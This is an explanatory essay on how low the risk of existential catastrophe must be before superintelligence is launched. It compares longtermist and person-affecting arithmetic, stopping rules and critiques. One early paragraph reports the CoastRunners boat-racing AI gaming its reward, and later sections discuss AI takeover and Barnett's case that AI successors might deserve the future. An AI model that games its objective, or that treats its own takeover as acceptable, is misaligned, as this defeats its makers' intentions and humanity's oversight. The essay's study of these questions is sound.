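# How Safe Must Advanced AI Be Before It Is Built? Near-Certainty, Moderate Odds and the Longtermist Argument

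## What does it mean to ask how safe AI must be?

Several AI companies aim to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Unlike a chess program, which beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else, a superintelligence would outdo the best chemists at chemistry and the best generals at strategy. Such a system might cure diseases that have always killed people, but it might also kill everyone. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about how small the risk of killing everyone must be before anyone should build one.

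People may not have long to decide how safe AI must be. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told the interviewer Tom Reed in June 2026 to expect superintelligence in roughly two to three years. Irving thinks that the leading companies' plans for controlling it could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

Much of the danger lies in alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, describe a harmless failure from 2016, when researchers at OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The object of the game is to finish the course first, but players also score points for hitting targets along the way. The AI found a spot where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly. It rammed other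 boats, set its own on fire and never finished the race, but it still scored more points than it could have by following the course. The worry about superintelligence is that the goal its makers write down could similarly differ from the goal they have in mind, in a system that nobody can stop.

Launch risk is the probability that launching superintelligence at a given time causes an existential catastrophe (extinction, or something comparably bad and permanent). In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) grants that superintelligence may arrive through a series of incremental advances and releases rather than a single launch, but he models a single event because it makes the trade-offs easier to see.

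### Wait, or go ahead?

Some people would wait until success is almost certain. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that "it will be done safely and controllably", along with strong public buy-in. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates the statement to 22 October 2025 and names Hinton, a pioneer of the field, and the political strategist Steve Bannon among its backers. The statement now has 71,390 signatures. It doesn't give a number for acceptable risk, though, and scientists could agree that superintelligence is "safe" while meaning a one in a hundred chance of disaster or one in a million. Expressed as a number, the near-certainty standard requires launch risk to be below 1 per cent, or far lower, before anyone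 launches.

Others would go ahead at moderate odds, meaning a roughly estimated chance of success, such as 80 or 90 per cent, that they consider good enough. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes, to its author's surprise, that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human abilities in all areas.) Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering dangerous surgery. The operation may kill the patient at once, but declining it would not keep the patient alive either.

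Hardly anyone in this argument wants superintelligence never to exist. Bostrom points out that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI and think building it with present methods would almost certainly end in doom, seem to favour building it after a very long delay. The dispute is therefore largely about timing, which could be settled by a fixed limit on risk or by a stopping rule. A stopping rule sets when to stop waiting and launch, whatever the risk is by then. It has to take account of the rate of safety progress, meaning the fraction by which launch risk falls with each further year of work. If the risk is 20 per cent today and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, it will be 18 per cent next year. Whether that reduction of two percentage points justifies waiting depends on what would be lost during the year and who would lose it.

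### What is at stake, and for whom

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why the term can't be defined simply as human extinction, its most obvious example. Humanity must die out eventually, so the concern is dying out early, and even that need not be a catastrophe if successors just as intelligent and sentient took our place. Some futures with plenty of people in them would also be about as bad as extinction, such as a nuclear war from which advanced civilisation never recovers or a totalitarian regime that technology makes permanent. Greaves's working definition therefore takes premature extinction as the benchmark and counts any event that is nearly as bad, or worse. If the test is how history actually turns out, nobody living just after a totalitarian takeover could be sure that it qualified, since the regime might yet fall. For this reason Greaves leans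 towards judging an event by how much it worsens humanity's prospects, which observers at the time can at least estimate.

Most writers weigh such a loss against the benefits using expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) gives a mundane example, in which an AI system has a 1 per cent chance of giving wrong medical advice and the average liability claim costs $500,000. The expected cost is $5,000 per consultation, although no single consultation costs that amount.

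The same arithmetic gives a crude test for launching. Let S be the value of carrying on without superintelligence, G the value of the future after a successful launch, and p the launch risk, and count a catastrophe as zero. Launching has the higher expected value when (1 − p) × G is greater than S, that is, when p is less than 1 − S/G. If success would make the future twice as valuable, the break-even risk is 50 per cent; if ten times as valuable, 90 per cent. If success would add only 1 per cent to an already splendid future, the break-even risk is about 1 per cent. Nearly all the disagreement is about S and G, which people estimate differently depending on whose lives they count and whether "without superintelligence" means for ever or only for now.

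Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone's well-being equally. A utilitarian doctor with one dose of a drug gives it to the patient who would gain most from it, whether friend or stranger. Utilitarians agree on this when the number of people is fixed, but *Population Ethics* explains that they disagree about acts that change how many people will ever exist.

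On the total view, the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being, which is the number of people multiplied by their average level. A world of 100 people at level 10 is as good as a world of 200 at level 5, since both contain 1,000 units. The view also implies that having a happy child makes the world better even if nobody else benefits. Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan was that we favour "making people happy" and are neutral about "making happy people". On this view, a couple who decide against having a child deprive no one, however happy the child would have been.

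Each view faces a well-known objection. The total view implies that a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of flourishing people, which Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. The reasoning behind person-affecting views, applied consistently, seems to imply that creating someone whose life is unrelenting misery makes the world no worse, and hardly anyone believes that. Neither objection has ended the debate, and people who argue about AI cannot wait until it is settled.

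Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, summarise longtermism as roughly the view that improving the long-term future should be among today's main moral priorities, where "long-term" means thousands or even millions of years. A longtermist judges a nuclear waste store partly by how it will affect anyone living above it in the year 12,000. The usual argument for longtermism is that most of the people who could ever live would live in the far future. The total view leads naturally to longtermism because it counts all of those possible people in full.

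The two views have very different implications for delaying AI. Extinction would kill everyone now alive, which is terrible on either view. On the total view, it would also prevent the well-being of everyone who might have lived afterwards, possibly over billions of years, so a decade's delay seems a small loss by comparison. On a person-affecting view, there is no such further loss, and the delay does serious harm because existing people go on dying of age and illness while they wait. Bostrom likewise holds that individual mortality stands out from the person-affecting perspective and existential risk from the impersonal one.

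### What a quoted percentage refers to

People in this debate often quote a single number, and two such numbers are seldom comparable as they stand.

The first question is what period the risk covers. Superintelligence brings a one-off danger when humanity makes the change, which writers on the subject call transition risk. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are state risks, dangers that persist for as long as the world stays as it is. An assessment of waiting has to include state risk as the background hazard, the yearly risk one stays exposed to while waiting. For a longtermist, that hazard is extinction from other causes, while for someone who counts only existing people it is mostly ordinary death.

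Yearly risks add up to more than people often expect. Suppose the background risk of extinction is a constant 0.1 per cent a year. The chance of surviving a century is then 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 0.905, so the risk per century is about 9.5 per cent. (Multiplying 0.1 by 100 gives 10, which is close, but this shortcut fails for larger risks. At 1 per cent a year it gives 100 per cent a century, when the correct figure is about 63.) Someone who puts a risk at 1 per cent may therefore mean a one-off risk, which humanity would very probably survive, or a yearly risk, which would more likely than not cause extinction within a century.

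Hendrycks and colleagues allow that the benefits of AI could justify the risks if the risks were negligible, and they give under 0.001 per cent per century as an example. Spread evenly, that limit is one chance in ten million each year. The corresponding limit for a launch depends on the risk during the rest of the century. If the launch were the only dangerous moment, its risk could be as high as the full century's limit, one chance in 100,000. If AI remained dangerous afterwards, the launch risk would have to be lower.

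A risk estimate depends on the conditions it assumes as much as on the period it covers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites two expert surveys, at 18 and 5 per cent, alongside the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from AI this century. Ord's figure is ten thousand times the limit that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, and it already assumes that humanity will work hard to reduce the danger. Without any effort at alignment, the risk would probably be far higher. The figure also includes the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence this century. If the chance of that were one half, and all the danger came from superintelligence, 10 per cent per century would imply a launch risk of 20 per cent.

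The question also depends on which outcome is meant. Researchers and executives often exchange estimates of "P(doom)", the subjective probability that AI ends in existential catastrophe. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" generally covers extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, but the exact scenarios vary with the speaker, and there is no standard method for calculating the number. Suppose two forecasters both give 5 per cent to extinction and a further 15 per cent to a permanent AI takeover that leaves people alive. If one counts only extinction as doom and the other counts both outcomes, they will report 5 and 20 per cent and seem to disagree, even though their forecasts are the same.

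The last confusion is between a risk and someone's confidence about it. Being 99 per cent confident that the risk is small is different from putting the risk at 1 per cent, because it leaves open how large the risk is if the analysis is wrong. If a team is 99 per cent confident that launch risk is 0.1 per cent, but the risk is 50 per cent if the team has misunderstood the system, then the overall risk is 0.99 × 0.1 plus 0.01 × 50, or about 0.6 per cent. That is six times the headline figure, and most of it comes from the chance of a mistaken analysis.

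Professions that make uncertain forecasts have rules for keeping confidence separate from likelihood. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which bind American intelligence analysts, forbid them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. IPCC (2005), the United Nations climate panel's guidance to its authors, has one scale for confidence in an analysis and another for the likelihood of an outcome. Verbal descriptions of probability can also mislead. "Almost certain" means 95 to 99 per cent on the intelligence scale, so a launch that was almost certain to go well could still carry a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, and would fail the near-certainty standard. The climate panel's "virtually certain" means above 99 per cent, which would meet the loosest version of that standard. The panel also warns that people take a 10 per cent chance of dying as worse news than a 90 per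 cent chance of surviving, so a launch may seem safer when its odds are given as a 90 per cent chance of success.

The stated limits on risk answer different questions. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the risk should be as low as 0.001 per cent per century before the benefits can justify it. Soares, in 2022, was defining a word for alignment researchers when he called an AI "safe" if deploying it carried at most a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. Bostrom calculates a break-even risk of 97 per cent, below which building superintelligence would lengthen the average remaining life of people now alive, if the only alternative were never to build it.

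## Why do longtermists put safety so far ahead of speed?

Bostrom's break-even risk of 97 per cent counts only people who are alive now. In his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste", he concluded that utilitarians who also count everyone who might live later should accept an enormous delay in return for a small gain in safety. The essay is about settling space and barely discusses AI, but longtermists who want to delay superintelligence usually start from its argument.

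### The cost of delay and the cost of extinction

Stars give out energy whether or not anybody uses it. A civilisation that spread among them could use that energy to support good lives, so every year humanity stays on Earth, it gives up lives that might have been lived.

Bostrom's cautious estimate of the loss starts with the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which contains about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at any time. With lifespans of about a century, a century's delay would prevent 10²³ lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion lives. Bostrom's larger estimate replaces biological people with simulated minds. A planet-sized computer drawing on one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, while a human brain needs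 perhaps 10¹⁷. Each star could then run 10²⁵ minds, and the loss would be roughly 10²⁹ lives a second.

Longtermists argue that whether humanity settles space matters far more than when. Utilitarians seem to have reason to hurry, since bringing settlement forward by a single second would do more good than almost any charity could. But a delay would lose only some of the lives that people could live in space, whereas extinction before leaving Earth would lose all of them. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could hardly change the date of departure by more than a few decades, so the loss from delay would be comparatively small.

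One line of algebra shows how long a delay a given reduction in risk can justify. Suppose the future could last T years, each equally valuable. A delay of D years forfeits a share D/T of the future's value, and reducing the probability of existential catastrophe by Δ saves a share Δ, so the delay is worthwhile if D is less than Δ × T. For a reduction of one percentage point and a future of a billion years, the limit is 0.01 × 1 billion, or 10 million years. The length of the future affects this result, but the number of people does not, because it multiplies both sides. (The exact figure is somewhat higher, because a delay loses nothing if humanity dies out anyway. If the risk falls from 20 to 19 per cent, the break-even delay is about 12.3 million years.) By the same formula, a decade's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a hundred million.

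Bostrom therefore told utilitarians to make reducing existential risk their "priority number one, two, three and four". He later turned this advice into maxipok, a rule of thumb for anyone trying to do good impartially. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues against maxipok, although William MacAskill is one of longtermism's best-known advocates.

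### What the calculation needs

The figure of 10 million years depends on several assumptions. Value has to add up across people, so that twice as many happy lives are about twice as good. A happy life in a million years has to count as much, or nearly as much, as one today. The future has to be very long if humanity avoids catastrophe, and good on the whole. And the delay has to make catastrophe less likely, which for superintelligence means that people use the time to make it safer.

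Bostrom observes that people who aren't utilitarians, and who value friendship, noble character or beauty as well as happiness, will reach the same conclusion if they think that more of these goods is better and that it doesn't matter when they exist. People who hold a person-affecting view will not reach this conclusion.

Even if every assumption holds, the calculation doesn't give a level of acceptable risk. If launch risk is 30 per cent and nobody can reduce it, waiting adds no safety. But if launch risk is only 0.1 per cent, low enough for some versions of the near-certainty standard, and another year's work would reduce it to 0.09 per cent, a longtermist should certainly wait the year. By Bostrom's arithmetic, that hundredth of a percentage point is worth a delay of 100,000 years. Longtermists can use the calculation to work out how long a delay a given gain in safety justifies, but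 they also need a stopping rule to decide when to launch.

### How long would the future last?

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts the total view for the sake of argument but disputes longtermists' arithmetic. Bostrom had claimed in 2013 that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, assuming that a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years. Thorstad objects that this calculation uses the risk over the whole billion years, but people alive now can mostly affect the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few. For humanity to have even one chance in a hundred million of lasting that long, the risk in each century has to be below about two in a million, and many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent.

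In *High risk, low reward*, also from 2023, Thorstad shows that people who think extinction is likely should value preventing it less than they usually do. Suppose that every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is four centuries' worth at a risk of 20 per cent and 999 at 0.1 per cent. If someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as dangerous as before, the chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving is worth v/r, which includes this century and everything expected afterwards, so r cancels and the gain is f × v. Removing all of this century's risk would therefore be worth one century of human life, which is a large gain but not an astronomical one.

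Longtermists can avoid this result if humanity is living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, when technology has outrun wisdom, and the risk will later fall to a very low level. Thorstad calculates that the perils would have to be short and the later safety nearly complete. If the risk is 20 per cent a century during the perils and eventually drops to 0.1 per cent, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life if the perils last two centuries, but less than half a century if they last twenty centuries. Similarly, someone with a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend should do a lot to survive until Monday, but someone who faces the same daily odds for a year will almost certainly die whatever happens, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

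These corrections can change practical estimates a great deal. In one of Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's models, spending $250 billion to cut biological risk by 1 per cent would save years of life at a cost of $18 to $50 each. Thorstad added a 20 per cent risk of extinction per century from all causes, assumed that the spending would help only in the present century, and got $35,000 to $100,000. The best global health charities can save a year of life for roughly $100. Thorstad also doubts that future populations will be as large as longtermists imagine. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever live if birth rates continue as they are.

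For AI, the most important reply is that superintelligence might itself end the time of perils, a possibility Thorstad sets aside in a footnote. Rendall (2024), in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, classes the danger from superintelligence as a one-off transition risk and adds that a benign superintelligence might suppress the other dangers too. Rendall thinks it reasonable to assume a 5 or 10 per cent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. A 10 per cent chance of surviving for a billion years still gives an expected 100 million years.

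Uncertainty about the yearly risk also lengthens the expected future. The Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, which gives humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years. Rendall cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks this rate is at least ten times too high. At a tenth of Stern's rate, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 37 per cent, so anyone who finds the two rates equally credible should put the chance at about 18 per cent. Nearly all of that 18 per cent comes from the possibility that Ng is right.

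In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) assumes worse odds and still sides with the longtermists. The post assumes a 10 per cent chance that near-permanent safety is possible and a 10 per cent chance that humanity survives long enough to reach it. Together these odds divide the value of preventing extinction by 100, which makes little difference when estimates of the number of future people reach 10⁵². A reader replied that the argument had changed and now requires a technology that can abolish nearly every other risk, so people who don't believe in superintelligence have no reason to accept it.

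That requirement also weakens the case for a very long delay. If a successful superintelligence would end the other dangers, delaying it prolongs our exposure to them. At 5 per cent a century, that exposure adds about one percentage point of risk every twenty years. A one-point reduction in launch risk would then justify a delay of about twenty years, compared with the 10 million years given by Bostrom's formula, which leaves out the danger of waiting.

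Discounting shrinks the figure further. If people value each year's benefits 1 per cent less than those of the year before, simply because they come later, one percentage point of safety is worth one year's delay. At 0.1 per cent, it is worth ten. Bostrom thought the argument could survive some discounting, but that a constant rate would have to be tiny. Most longtermists reject this kind of discount because a death seems no less bad for happening later. At 1 per cent a year, one death today would count for as much as 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now. Stern's 0.1 per cent instead reflects the chance that nobody will be left to enjoy the benefits, so its justification depends on the estimate of extinction risk.

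### Distant effects and tiny probabilities

A long future is a reason to wait only if waiting improves it, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can know whether it would. The effects nobody can foresee may outweigh the foreseeable ones, a problem these philosophers call cluelessness. For example, Thorstad recounts that Ord and others who worry about existential risk think research into deflecting asteroids is a bad idea, even though it is meant to protect humanity, because miners and armies would probably use the technology too and would be more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it. A pause in AI development could similarly backfire, for instance by letting less careful developers take the lead.

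Longtermists can reply that extinction is a special case. The effects of most acts fade with time or get lost among the effects of others, but an extinct species stays extinct, so someone who prevents extinction doesn't need to trace the consequences through each century. This is a good answer to the worry about predicting effects in the year one million, but it doesn't help us judge whether a particular delay makes extinction more or less likely. That remains a hard question about politics and engineering over the next few decades.

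Another objection, called fanaticism, is that expected value lets tiny probabilities of enormous gains decide everything. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. However unlikely the promise, the mugger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Some longtermist calculations look uncomfortably similar. Bentham's Bulldog assumes only a 0.01 per cent chance that 10⁵² people could live in the future, and calculates that lowering existential risk by one part in 10²⁰ would still add 10²⁸ lives in expectation. Bostrom's formula would likewise justify a decade's delay, during which hundreds of millions of people would die, for a one in a hundred million reduction in risk that nobody could measure.

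An upper limit on value would defeat the mugger, since no reward could then be large enough to outweigh its tiny probability. But MacAskill and Assadi describe an awkward consequence: the worth of an act today would depend on how close the universe already is to that limit, and hence on how well life went in ancient societies or on alien planets.

For AI, longtermists can give a simpler defence because the probabilities are not tiny. Rendall makes this point about the chance of long-term survival, and it also applies to launch risk. If a ten-year pause would cut the risk from 20 to 10 per cent, thinking the pause worth considering doesn't require fanaticism. The charge of fanaticism becomes more serious as the risk falls and each further year of work reduces it by less.

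### What if the long future is miserable?

Bostrom assumes that the future will be good on the whole. In *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?* (2024), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew notes that most efforts to make a long happy future more likely also make a long miserable one more likely, though by less. People who maximise expected value can accept this, but Pettigrew shows that risk-averse people, who give extra weight to the worst outcomes, should prefer to hasten extinction given the same probabilities and values.

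Suppose, for example, that survival brings a 70 per cent chance of a future worth 100 and a 30 per cent chance of one worth −100, and that extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 70 − 30, or 40. One risk-averse rule starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability. Under this rule, survival is worth −100 + 0.7² × 200, or −2, which is slightly worse than extinction.

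Pettigrew argues that morality requires a risk-averse rule, and presents the result as a challenge to longtermism, not as an argument for extinction. According to *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, the philosopher Lara Buchak has also argued that people should avoid risk by default in moral decisions, especially those that mainly affect future people.

Some critics deny that anyone has to defer to other people's attitudes to risk. They add that future people are especially hard to defer to, since our choices determine which people will exist. Others take the conclusion as evidence that the risk-averse rule is wrong. The probabilities are also open to dispute. One reader of MacAskill and Assadi's work doubted that the future would contain vast numbers of lives not worth living, because people who would rather die could end their lives. The reader made an exception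 for suffering that someone creates deliberately as a threat.

Even longtermists who reject Pettigrew's conclusion have reason to ask what kind of catastrophe a launch might cause, because a single figure for launch risk combines outcomes that differ greatly in value. If an AI killed everyone and then did nothing of moral importance, the future would be worth zero. It would be worth far less than zero if the AI kept enormous numbers of beings in misery.

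### Futures that survive but fall short

Survival may also be the smaller part of the problem. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century but that, if it survives, its future will be only 10 per cent as good as the best it could achieve. The expected value is then 8 per cent of the best. Eliminating all existential risk would raise this to 10 per cent. Leaving the risk unchanged but making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain 36 times as large. MacAskill says these numbers are close to his own views, but he is much less sure that anyone knows how to achieve such an improvement.

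Reducing the risk of extinction can even lower the expected value of the future. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a world in which terrorists have a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity with engineered germs. A strong world government would eliminate that risk but entrench authoritarian rule, making the future 5 per cent worse for ever. If an undamaged future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. Anyone who strictly follows maxipok would still have to set it up, because it removes the risk of extinction.

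To keep the two effects apart, MacAskill and Assadi split the value of any act into two terms:

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

Here P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. x stands for acting, and b for doing nothing useful. The first term is the gain from safety, which for the world government is 0.01 × 100, or 1. The second is the change in the quality of the future, which is 1 × (95 − 100), or −5. Maxipok includes only the gain from safety.

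This would do no harm if every possible future were either nearly worthless or nearly perfect, and MacAskill and Assadi consider several reasons for thinking so. Any reasonably good civilisation might eventually discover what is right and do it, but an immortal dictator might discover what is right and not care. Value might have a low ceiling that most surviving civilisations would reach, but there seems to be no matching floor, since more suffering can always make a terrible world worse. Or the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than any other, so that nothing else counts for much. Even then, different groups might divide up the galaxy and only some of them make the best use of their share, which would leave a future between the two extremes.

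Readers of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the case, defended the rule. One pointed out that Bostrom had offered it only as a rule of thumb, which can be useful without always being right. The same reader suggested that most bad arrangements that became permanent would lose more than nine-tenths of the future's value, so they would count as existential catastrophes, which people following maxipok would already try to prevent. Another reader thought that America, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent.

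MacAskill and Assadi's criticism could support either more delay or less. They suggest postponing AGI partly to give humanity longer to deliberate before its values and institutions become fixed. That might justify waiting even after further work had stopped lowering launch risk. But if only a worldwide police state could enforce the delay, delaying might do the future more harm than good.

### Do AI successors count?

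The writer Matthew Barnett argues that the astronomical waste argument doesn't carry over from other extinction risks to AI. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to settle the galaxy, but an AI that did the same might settle it itself. Utilitarians count the well-being of anyone who can have it, whatever their species or physical makeup, so they have no obvious reason to regard a galaxy of contented AIs as a waste. Barnett concludes that longtermists who would delay AI to prevent a takeover are mostly relying on a preference for the human species, which isn't a utilitarian reason. A utilitarian could argue for delay by claiming, for example, that AIs would lack conscious experience or would cause immense suffering, but Barnett thinks hardly anyone has made such a case carefully.

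Barnett gives several reasons to think AI successors might matter morally. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm, so it may arise in many kinds of complex minds. AIs learn largely from human writing and will probably absorb some human ideas about what is valuable. And most humans are not utilitarians. They show little desire to fill the universe with happy beings, and many would rather preserve nature than convert it into something that produces more well-being.

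Bostrom's formula can accommodate the objection. If an AI civilisation would be worth a fraction a of a human one, preventing a takeover saves only 1 − a of the future's value, and one percentage point of safety is worth a delay of (1 − a) × 10 million years. That is still a million years if a is 0.9, and it falls to ten years only if a is 0.999999. For Barnett's objection to succeed, AI lives would therefore have to be worth almost exactly as much as human ones, or more. Barnett answers that an AI civilisation could turn out much better or much worse than a human one, and that nobody has good grounds for assuming either. But a total utilitarian would be indifferent only if these possibilities balanced almost perfectly, and if a came out even slightly above 1, the same arithmetic would favour letting the AIs take over.

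Most of Barnett's critics think that a is well below 1. They argue that humans certainly have experiences that matter, but that it is an open question whether AIs will. One critic argued that people who deliberately use resources to create good lives could produce vastly more well-being than other activity would ever produce as a by-product. On this view, the comparison depends on whether humans or AIs are more likely to try to create such lives.

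Another critic offered a toy model with a million possible sets of values. Humans hold a thousand of them, including the critic's own, and give each an equal share of the future, so the critic's values get one part in a thousand. An AI whose values were picked at random from the million would give the critic's values, on average, one part in a million. The same reasoning applies to utilitarianism, since some humans are already utilitarians and nobody knows whether the AIs would be.

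Barnett responded that human values drift too. Utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago and future generations may abandon it, yet few people think it is a catastrophe when one generation replaces another. The critic agreed that this was a worry, but expected to have much more in common with future humans than with an unaligned AI.

Some critics would delay advanced AI to keep the choice open. Humans can still hand over the galaxy later if AIs turn out to deserve it, but human extinction can't be reversed. Barnett objects that this leaves the decision to human values, whose authority is in dispute. Waiting isn't neutral either, since people alive now will keep dying in the meantime.

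The disagreement also affects what counts as launch risk, since Greaves's definition of existential catastrophe makes an exception for worthy successors. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds the leading arguments that AIs would seize power unconvincing, and mentions that one could also resist the alarm by holding that humanity's replacements might be wiser and more numerous. A total utilitarian who took this view would count a takeover towards launch risk only if the successors' lives went badly or if there was nobody to have a life at all.

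## Does longtermism require near-certainty, or only waiting while waiting helps?

Bostrom's formula leaves out the danger of waiting, and a longtermist who includes it gets a rule for when to stop waiting. Damon Binder worked out one such rule in 2021, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. Binder supposes that humanity can launch a superintelligence whenever it likes. If the system is aligned, humanity achieves its full potential and faces no further danger, but if it isn't, humanity dies out. The only aim is to make the good outcome as likely as possible, so delay is harmful only because something else might kill everyone first.

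Let h be the yearly background hazard and p the launch risk when humanity launches. The chance of surviving t years of waiting is e^(−ht), so the overall chance of success is

e^(−ht) × (1 − p)

Another year of waiting shrinks the first factor by a fraction h, but it also gives researchers time to lower p, which raises the second factor, 1 − p. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the proportional gain in 1 − p is greater than h. Suppose launch risk is 20 per cent, a year's work removes a tenth of it, and h is 0.1 per cent. The chance that a launch would succeed then rises from 80 to 82 per cent, a proportional gain of 2.5 per cent. That is greater than the 0.1 per cent loss, so humanity should wait.

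The gain gets smaller as the risk falls. If k is the rate of safety progress, a year's work lowers p by about k × p, and the proportional gain is kp/(1 − p). Setting this equal to h and solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

p = h/(h + k)

With h at 0.1 per cent and k at 10 per cent, the answer is 0.1/10.1, or about 1 per cent. At that point, waiting another year would raise the chance of a successful launch from 99 to 99.1 per cent, which only just offsets the danger of waiting. The table gives the answer for four pairs of rates. Its last two columns assume that launch risk starts at 20 per cent, so launching at once would have an 80 per cent chance of success.

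| Background hazard (h), per year | Rate of safety progress (k), per year | Launch when risk reaches | Length of wait | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 30 years | 96% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 79 years | 84% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 8 years | 84% |
| 0.003% | 10% | 0.03% | 65 years | 99.8% |

Only the ratio of h to k affects the limit, which comes out below 1 per cent when k is more than 99 times h. A longtermist who expects fast progress in a fairly safe world should therefore insist on near-certainty. Another who expects slow progress in a dangerous world should launch at 9 per cent, although both want exactly the same thing. (A government that cares mainly about its own survival faces a higher h than humanity does, so safer methods may tempt it to launch too early.)

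### How dangerous is it to wait?

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, Stephen McAleese tries to quantify and compare the state risks that build up during a delay with the transition risk of a launch, which he calls a step risk.

McAleese guessed that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, a figure between his guess of 90 per cent for a world that had done no alignment work and Ord's 10 per cent for this century. He also guessed that each further year of research would lower the risk by one percentage point. For the state risks he used Ord's 2020 estimates, which put nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at about 1 in 1,000 per century each, and natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers add very little. The total is about 0.003 per cent a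 year, roughly 1/300 of the reduction from a year's research. McAleese concluded that humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without much harm if state risks were the only other danger.

Other new technologies could reverse that conclusion. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen man-made dangers and 1 in 50 from other man-made dangers. Together these make about 8 per cent, nearly as much as Ord's figure for AI. Spread evenly over the century, they would raise the background hazard from 0.003 to about 0.09 per cent a year. At 10 per cent safety progress, the launch limit would then rise from 0.03 to 0.9 per cent, so a longtermist's limit can change thirtyfold depending on whether the hazard includes technologies that don't exist yet.

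Step risks don't arrive evenly, so the order of inventions matters too. Suppose a dangerous biotechnology is about to appear and carries an 8 per cent risk of extinction, which an aligned superintelligence would prevent. Launching the superintelligence first, at a launch risk of 12 per cent, gives an 88 per cent chance of success. If humanity instead faces the biotechnology first and launches later at a risk of 5 per cent, the chance is 0.92 × 0.95, or 87.4 per cent, which is slightly worse. If the extra time cut launch risk to 4 per cent, waiting would be slightly better. McAleese prefers to avoid this choice by slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a policy known as differential technological development. He admits that this would take a great deal of international cooperation.

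The hazard may also grow over time. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a world in which a number of people or groups could each use biotechnology to end civilisation. If their number stays constant and civilisation has an even chance of lasting 600 years, the hazard is about 0.12 per cent a year. If their number instead grows by 1 per cent a year from the same starting level, civilisation has an even chance of lasting only about 190 years. In Binder's model the launch limit depends on the current hazard, so it would rise too, from about 1.1 per cent at the start to 3 per cent a century later.

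Forecasters with good records are less worried than Ord. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses hazard rates from a forecasting tournament on existential risk to estimate how much such risk reduces the benefits of scientific progress. At the rate implied by the superforecasters, who did unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, it makes essentially no difference whether the dangerous period begins next year or in fifteen years. A longtermist who trusts them therefore has less reason to hurry than one who trusts Ord.

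### How quickly does safety improve?

McAleese expected launch risk to fall linearly. A reader doubted that cutting the risk from 50 to 49 per cent would take as long as cutting it from 2 to 1. McAleese agreed that the easiest discoveries come first, but replied that the field would also gain researchers, and that their work would become more relevant as the systems they studied came to resemble the first superintelligence.

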